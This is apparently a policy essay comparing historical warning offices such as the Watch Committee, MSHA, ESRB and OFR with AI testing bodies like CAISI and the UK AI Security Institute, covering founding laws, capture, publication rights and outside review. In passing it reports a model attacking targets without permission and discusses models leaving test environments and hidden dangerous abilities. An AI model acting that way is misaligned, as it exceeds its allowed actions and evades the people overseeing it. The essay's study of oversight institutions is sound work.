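| Watch Committee | Agreement between agencies | The agencies | Promised everything significant, but agencies kept some messages back | Secret weekly report in negotiated wording |
| National Intelligence Officer for Warning | Director's directive | Intelligence budget | Through the agencies | Secret warnings, normally with the director's approval |
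| MSHA | Acts of 1969 and 1977 | Congress | Can enter any mine | Yes |
| ESRB | EU regulation of 2010 | European Central Bank | Can request data from authorities | Yes, if its board agrees |
| Office of Financial Research (OFR) | Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 | Fees on large financial companies | Can compel reports | Yearly report, plus testimony that nobody may review first |
| US center for testing AI (CAISI) | Executive decision | Congress | Only if developers agree | No legal right |
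| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | Government budget | Only if developers agree | No legal right, but publishes regularly |
| EU scientific panel | AI Act and a 2025 regulation | European Commission | Can ask the AI Office to demand it | Most opinions, but no rule on alerts |

| Office | Who can silence it | Who must answer it | Dependence on those it watches | State in December 2026 |
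|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch Committee | The agencies | Nobody | None | Closed in 1975 |
| National Intelligence Officer for Warning | The director | The agencies, from 1992 | None | Ended in 2011 |
| MSHA | Labor secretary | Mine owners, who can appeal | Moderate: owners keep many of the records | Working |
| ESRB | Its own board | Recipients of recommendations | Moderate: some recipients have votes | Working |
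| OFR | Treasury secretary, through staffing | Nobody | Low | Open, but shrinking from 205 staff to about 72 |
| CAISI | White House and commerce secretary | Nobody | High | Open, with no permanent director |
| UK AI Security Institute | Technology secretary | Nobody | High | Working |
| EU scientific panel | AI Office, which can close an alert | AI Office, which must decide but need not explain | Low | Working, with no known alert |

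MSHA has the strongest legal position of the eight offices, yet it failed to act on what its inspectors saw at Upper Big Branch. Legal powers cannot make an office competent. Comparing the eight offices is more useful for explaining how competent ones lose their influence.

### What a founding law protects

Government agencies end more often than political scientists long assumed. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that of 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251 had ended by the close of 1997. He gives the share as 62%, although 251 of 426 is 59%. Averaged over all the years the agencies existed, about 4% ended each year. At that rate, half of any group would be gone after about 18 years. Warning offices have not been especially short-lived by that standard, since the Watch Committee lasted 25 years and the warning officer's post more than 30.

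Agencies that Congress created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The eight offices fit this finding, since the two that closed had no founding law. But a founding law only moves the decision to close an office to the legislature. The Bureau of Mines had such a law, and it closed after Republicans targeted three Interior Department science agencies during the 1994 campaign and then won control of Congress.

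A law also protects an agency less than these figures suggest. Lewis counted an agency as ended only if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. By that test OFR has survived, although the Treasury plans to run it with about a third of the staff it had in January 2025.

The risk of closure also rose by about 67% under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began, and it roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress. CAISI faced both conditions in 2025 and had no founding law. If Lewis's estimates applied to CAISI, the two political conditions alone would have made its closure in a given year about 3.3 times as likely as that of a similar agency facing neither.

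The Trump administration kept CAISI anyway. An administration has little to gain from closing an office when it can rename it, change its tasks and replace its director. The comparison with Lewis's data is loose, though, because he left out advisory bodies, research institutions and offices too small for the government's official manual. He would probably have excluded the Watch Committee, the warning officer's post and CAISI.

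Fee funding protected OFR from Congress, where opponents tried and failed five times to close it or cut most of its money, but it did not stop the Treasury from cutting the staff. The other cases also suggest that who decides how to spend the money matters more than where it comes from. The British institute has an ordinary government budget and publishes freely, while CAISI kept its appropriation in 2026 but lost influence. Fees would suit an AI watcher only if they were compulsory, as OFR's are, because voluntary payments would give developers something else to withhold.

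### Being right, being wrong and being closed

Accuracy has done little to protect warning offices. Charles Allen was right about Kuwait, yet two years later Robert Gates declined to raise the rank of the warning officer's post. In 2025 the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council lost the job after refusing to rethink an assessment that hurt the administration's case in court. Decades earlier, according to Lewis, the Eisenhower administration's agriculture secretary abolished the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which had angered members of Congress with unwelcome forecasts of cotton prices. The Bureau had other enemies, including the main conservative farm lobby.

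Being wrong has not reliably hurt offices either. Mining disasters in 1968 and 1976 led Congress to strengthen federal inspectors' powers. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) missed the 2008 crisis and kept its job of monitoring the world economy. Of the offices covered here, only the Watch Committee closed soon after a clear failure, 17 months after it failed to warn of the October 1973 war.

| Change | What came before | Who took over the duty |
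|---|---|---|
| Watch Committee closed, 1975 | Failure to warn of the 1973 war | A new warning staff, immediately |
| Strategic Warning Staff disbanded, 1982 | Long disputes over its role | A National Warning Staff |
| Bureau of Mines closed, 1995–96 | Change of party in Congress | A health institute, for safety research |
| Warning officer's post ended, 2011 | Probably a review of the director's office | Every analyst |
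| OFR cut, 2017–18 and 2025–26 | Change of president | The remaining staff |
| CAISI sidelined, 2026 | Alarm over models' hacking skills | Treasury and two security agencies, for cyber tests |

After a warning office fails, leaders still want somebody to warn them, so they build a replacement. When nothing has gone wrong recently, they are more likely to give the duty to warn to people who already have other work. The warning function is therefore more at risk in a calm period than after a failure.

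The pattern rests on very few cases, and Lewis's broader data partly contradicts it. He found that agencies were about two and a half times as likely to end in wartime, when presidents reorganise the government to fight. CAISI doesn't fit the pattern either. It lost ground when its subject became urgent, because more powerful departments then wanted the work.

### Showing capture rather than assuming it

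When a watchdog fails, critics often say that the industry has captured it. Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that most such claims rest on thin evidence. By their definition, capture happens when an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should state a view of the public interest that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of that shift.

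Their example of weak evidence is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created a federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Writers have repeatedly quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it only records what an observer with a stake in the outcome expected. CAISI's mission to be industry's "primary point of contact" is similarly weak evidence. It is a good reason to watch for capture, but it does not show that anyone softened a finding.

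The limits MSHA put on its toughest sanction in 1990 come closer to meeting the test. They favoured mine owners, and mining companies supported one of them, but MSHA also had its own reasons, so this does not show that industry influence caused the limits. If a government can capture an office as an industry can, the IMF is the strongest case in the earlier history, because officials from some large countries openly pressed staff to change their conclusions. Even there, the evaluators did not trace a missed warning to a particular complaint.

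A warning office makes no rules, so the definition needs adjusting. Successful pressure would lead staff to weaken or delay a warning, or never write it, which is harder to detect than a lenient rule. Carpenter and Moss admit that their demanding standard may miss real cases. An institution watching AI could make it easier to tell whether pressure had worked by keeping dated drafts of its findings and a log of every conversation with developers about them.

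Dependence on an industry's information is also weak evidence of capture. *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to the same book, discusses Nolan McCarty's work on complex industries. McCarty argues that regulators may appear to favour companies simply because they need to learn from them, and that the results may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. The American and British testers both depend on companies for information in this way.

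The remedy depends on how bad the capture is. If an office does more harm than good, replacing or abolishing it makes sense. Moss and Carpenter suspect that such offices are rare, and that most captured offices still do some good and need repair. To justify abolishing an AI tester, a critic would therefore have to show both that developers have influenced it and that the public would be better off without it.

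In the cases of 2011 to 2026, superiors did more visible damage to the offices than the people being watched did. Superiors ended the warning officer's post, made cuts at OFR and gave orders to CAISI. The book includes related evidence on mine safety. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees measurably changed enforcement, beyond the industry's influence, and that regulators became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. Rules against conflicts of interest are worth having, but they do not deal with pressure from superiors.

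### How the choice of cases biases the picture

Lewis describes an earlier study by Herbert Kaufman, who found that only 27 of 421 federal agencies had ended. Kaufman looked at agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973, which made agencies look more permanent than they were.

The eight offices here are a sample biased toward failure. Inquiries, audits and declassified files exist mostly because something went wrong, so an office that warned quietly and well for decades is less likely to have been written about. Five of the eight are American, and American agencies face unusually sharp changes of direction when a new president takes office. None of the eight forecasts storms or floods. Storm and flood forecasters learn within days whether they were right, and few politicians gain from silencing them, so including them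 would probably make warning offices look sturdier.

The AI bodies raise a different problem, because the oldest dates from 2023 and much of what they tell officials is secret. CAISI may have given private warnings that worked. For these reasons, the cases cannot show how often warning offices fail, but they are good evidence of how failures happen.

### One office, with a law behind it

A government that wants warning about AI can give the duty to one office or spread it over many. When the warning officer's post ended, no senior official was left whose main duty was to notice a missed warning, which is a reason to have a single office. The argument against one is that specialists know more. Pat Lang, a Middle East expert, reached a starker conclusion about Kuwait than the warning officer did, and the National Security Agency understands break-ins better than CAISI does.

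Expert agencies can run the tests in their own fields while one office assembles the results and is accountable for any danger that everyone missed. Such gaps already exist. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks the center should test for. A model that escapes its test environment would not fit those examples until it attacked someone. Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy proposed a White House team, which would have better access to the president than a Commerce Department office but would be easier to close.

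OFR is the best argument for setting a minimum size in an office's founding law, since the Treasury could shrink it so far without any new law. But legislators have to guess the right minimum, and a fully staffed office may still fail to warn. For AI, a minimum budget would work better than a minimum headcount, since testing uses a great deal of computing and a few excellent engineers may matter more than many average ones.

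The House Science Committee's draft bill for CAISI, which the committee approved in June 2026, sets maximums where OFR's experience suggests minimums are needed. It would let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. That would help with recruitment, but the secretary could still hire none. A law can also make bad terms permanent, and the draft's ban on using developers' information to regulate them could be one such term.

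### Publishing findings and getting an answer

The case for a legal right to publish comes from the summer of 2026, when one government's testers kept naming models and the other government's reportedly had to stop. The security objections apply mainly to detailed findings, so the director could publish a short result on a fixed schedule and keep the methods secret.

A more serious worry is that companies will stop cooperating with a tester that embarrasses them. The British evidence so far suggests otherwise. On 28 September the UK institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had attacked targets without permission, and OpenAI still gave the institute GPT-6.2 Astra to test in November. But this is only one company over two months, and OpenAI might be less cooperative after a finding that delayed a profitable release.

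A duty to answer would do more for an AI watcher than publication alone. Luxembourg's parliament did not pass a mortgage law in the three years after an ESRB warning, but passed it within about five months of the ESRB's formal recommendation. However, people who will have to answer a request have a reason to weaken it before it is issued. Gates's 1992 procedure partly guarded against this by having the warning officer write the warning and the agencies reply afterwards.

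In Europe, the AI Office has two weeks to decide on an alert, and the ESRB requires recipients to justify doing nothing. A good AI rule could combine the short deadline with the written reasons and send a copy to a committee of the legislature. It should also name the official who has to sign the reply, because no particular person is responsible if the duty falls on "the government".

### Distance from the industry

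Congress moved mine inspectors out of the Interior Department in 1977 because the Interior secretary was also responsible for developing minerals. CAISI has a similar conflict because it sits in the Commerce Department, whose job is economic growth, and its mission includes protecting American AI companies from foreign regulation.

One drawback of the mining reform was that it separated the inspectors from the researchers who studied explosions. Moving CAISI could cut it off from NIST's measurement scientists in the same way. The other homes some lawmakers have considered are not neutral either. The Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, according to Transformer, and the Pentagon wants to use AI. A simpler step would be to leave the center where it is and delete the promotional duties from its mission. This would not remove the commerce secretary's interest in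 growth, but it would give staff a clear duty to cite.

Formal separation also matters less if the office depends on others for all its expertise. Moss and Carpenter describe a comparison by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who found that American public-health agencies had kept more independence from industry than the bureau that oversees gun dealers, partly because they had built up their own scientific expertise. This is another argument for CAISI to pay enough to keep experts for more than a year or two.

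### A second watcher and an outside review

Dividing oversight among several bodies makes it harder for an industry to win over all of them. Moss and Carpenter cite economists who modelled this in the 1990s, and contrast their work with McCarty's argument that the real problem in complex industries is often a lack of expertise. Splitting a small pool of experts could leave each body weaker and more dependent on the companies it oversees.

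AI testing has this shortage. A second American tester would compete with CAISI for the same few people, and developers could take their models to whichever was friendlier. A foreign tester avoids most of these problems because it hires largely from its own labour market and answers to a different government. The White House could not tell the British institute to stop publishing. The House bill would help by letting CAISI share information and exchange staff with similar bodies abroad, except those in countries that US law treats as adversaries. But the American and British testers rely on the same companies for access, so a company could shut out both at once.

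Regular outside review also has good precedents. The experts the federal health institute chose to examine MSHA asked a harder question than MSHA's own reviewers had, and the IMF's independent evaluators found faults that managers had left in place after earlier reviews identified them. OFR, by contrast, reported success on its own performance measures in a year when it lost 47% of its workforce.

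A review that counts only misses would push an office to warn about everything, so it should count false alarms as well. But false alarms usually show up sooner than misses. Suppose the imaginary office catches 90% of dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of quiet months, and dangers arise in 2% of months. After two years, reviewers would probably have seen two false alarms and no danger at all. Even after ten years, there would be only about two dangers. An office that catches 90% of dangers would catch both 81% of the time, and one that catches only half would do so 25% of the time, so a perfect record would be fairly weak evidence of skill. For the first few years, a simple count of errors would therefore mostly penalize the office for issuing warnings.

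Reviewers can reduce this bias by asking the office to attach a probability and a date to each warning, and by judging whether the evidence at the time justified the warning. They should also examine cases where the office gave no warning. Moss and Carpenter report a similar proposal from Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz, who want the White House office that reviews new regulations to examine agencies' failures to act. With AI, reviewers could also run a check that was impossible with the Soviet army, by giving the testers a model with a deliberately hidden dangerous ability and seeing whether they find it.

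### Where the comparison breaks

Institutions watching AI depend more on the cooperation of those they watch than any earlier warning office did. American analysts counted Iraqi tanks in July 1990 without Iraq's permission, and federal inspectors can enter a coal mine without the owner's consent. But an unreleased AI model sits on its developer's computers, where outsiders cannot see it or tell that it exists. A few companies hold nearly all the evidence, and in the United States and Britain they can legally refuse to share a model or share it for only four days. The EU's AI Office can now demand documents, but its power over models that are not yet on the market is uncertain.

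The timetable for warning about AI is different as well. In 1992 Gates limited formal warning to developments no more than six months away, and John Gentry and Joseph Gordon put the range of strategic warning at six months to two years. The British institute found in spring 2026 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every four months. At that pace they would grow nearly threefold in six months and 64-fold in two years. Warning two years ahead would mean describing the effects of models that nobody has yet designed, but six months would be too short to pass most laws. Luxembourg took more than four years to act on a warning about mortgages.

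This favours measures that officials prepare before they know which warning will come. A government could decide in advance what it will do when a model reaches a given level, so that it can act on the warning without first debating the response. Choosing the level is difficult because AI watchers have no agreed list of warning signs. In 1948 British and American analysts could draw up a long list of signs of a Soviet attack because they knew roughly what armies do before they march. California's law uses the term "catastrophic risk", the EU's uses "systemic risk", and CAISI's mission relies on a few examples. The House bill would give the center's director 180 days to define which AI systems it covers, but does not require a list of events to warn of.

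Without that list, nobody can say for certain whether a warning was false. The arithmetic of false alarms still applies, but its inputs are unknown because there is no record of past AI disasters from which to estimate how often real dangers arise. A first list could draw on the incidents and tests of 2026, and might include a model leaving its test environment without permission or breaking into a network while a competent security team tries to stop it.

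AI watchers have an advantage over earlier warning analysts because they can repeat their tests. An analyst in 1990 could not rerun Iraq's build-up to see how often it ended in an invasion, but the British institute could run GPT-6.2 Astra against the same network twelve times. Such tests measure what a model can do, but they provide much less information about who will use it and for what. Warning analysts faced the same problem when they knew an army's strength but not its orders.

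### The American center, row by row

CAISI is the hardest test of the comparison because, on paper, it lacks nearly everything that protected other offices. No law founded it or makes it independent, though PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its name has also changed with the president's vocabulary. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that a September order told departments to replace "AI" with "SI", and that some still have not.

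The administration has asked for more money for CAISI, so funding is not its worst problem. Its access to models is also better than a voluntary scheme might suggest. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements of May 2026 cover testing both before and after a model's release. If a company left the scheme, CAISI could still test the company's released models, because anyone can buy access to them. But it would lose the ability to test models before release, which is what makes it a warning office.

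Its position on publishing is poor and unclear. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources described a pause while officials carried out the June executive order. That reason should have weakened by autumn, because officials finished the voluntary testing framework in August. Instead, the secrecy extended to the framework, which the White House had not released as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued, despite an agreement they had reached that month, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

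The center still publishes guidance. On 24 November, NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), seeking public comments on how to measure the help a model gives its users. The assessments the center has published since June mostly concern Chinese models, but officials may not be holding back only the American results. In a letter of 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained that the center had refused to publish findings on how Chinese AI manipulates content (Khanna 2026). He also asked the Commerce Department to justify, by 1 September, the departures of two directors, the missing documents about testing agreements and the blocked reports.

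The center's greatest weakness is that nobody has to respond to its findings. Its staff had apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos model before the administration restricted it, yet Transformer found little sign that the tests affected the decision. More money, permanent legal status and even a right to publish would not have changed that. The second weakness is that the White House can remove the director within days, and the center's staff now reportedly answer informally to an office there. A director in that position has little reason to press an unwelcome finding. The third weakness, and the hardest to fix, is the center's dependence on developers, since only Congress could require companies to hand over unreleased models.

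The first weakness is the easiest to reduce. The president could order the agencies that receive a CAISI finding to reply in writing within two weeks, much as Gates ordered the intelligence agencies to respond to the warning officer in 1992. The order would not need an act of Congress, though a later president could cancel it just as easily.
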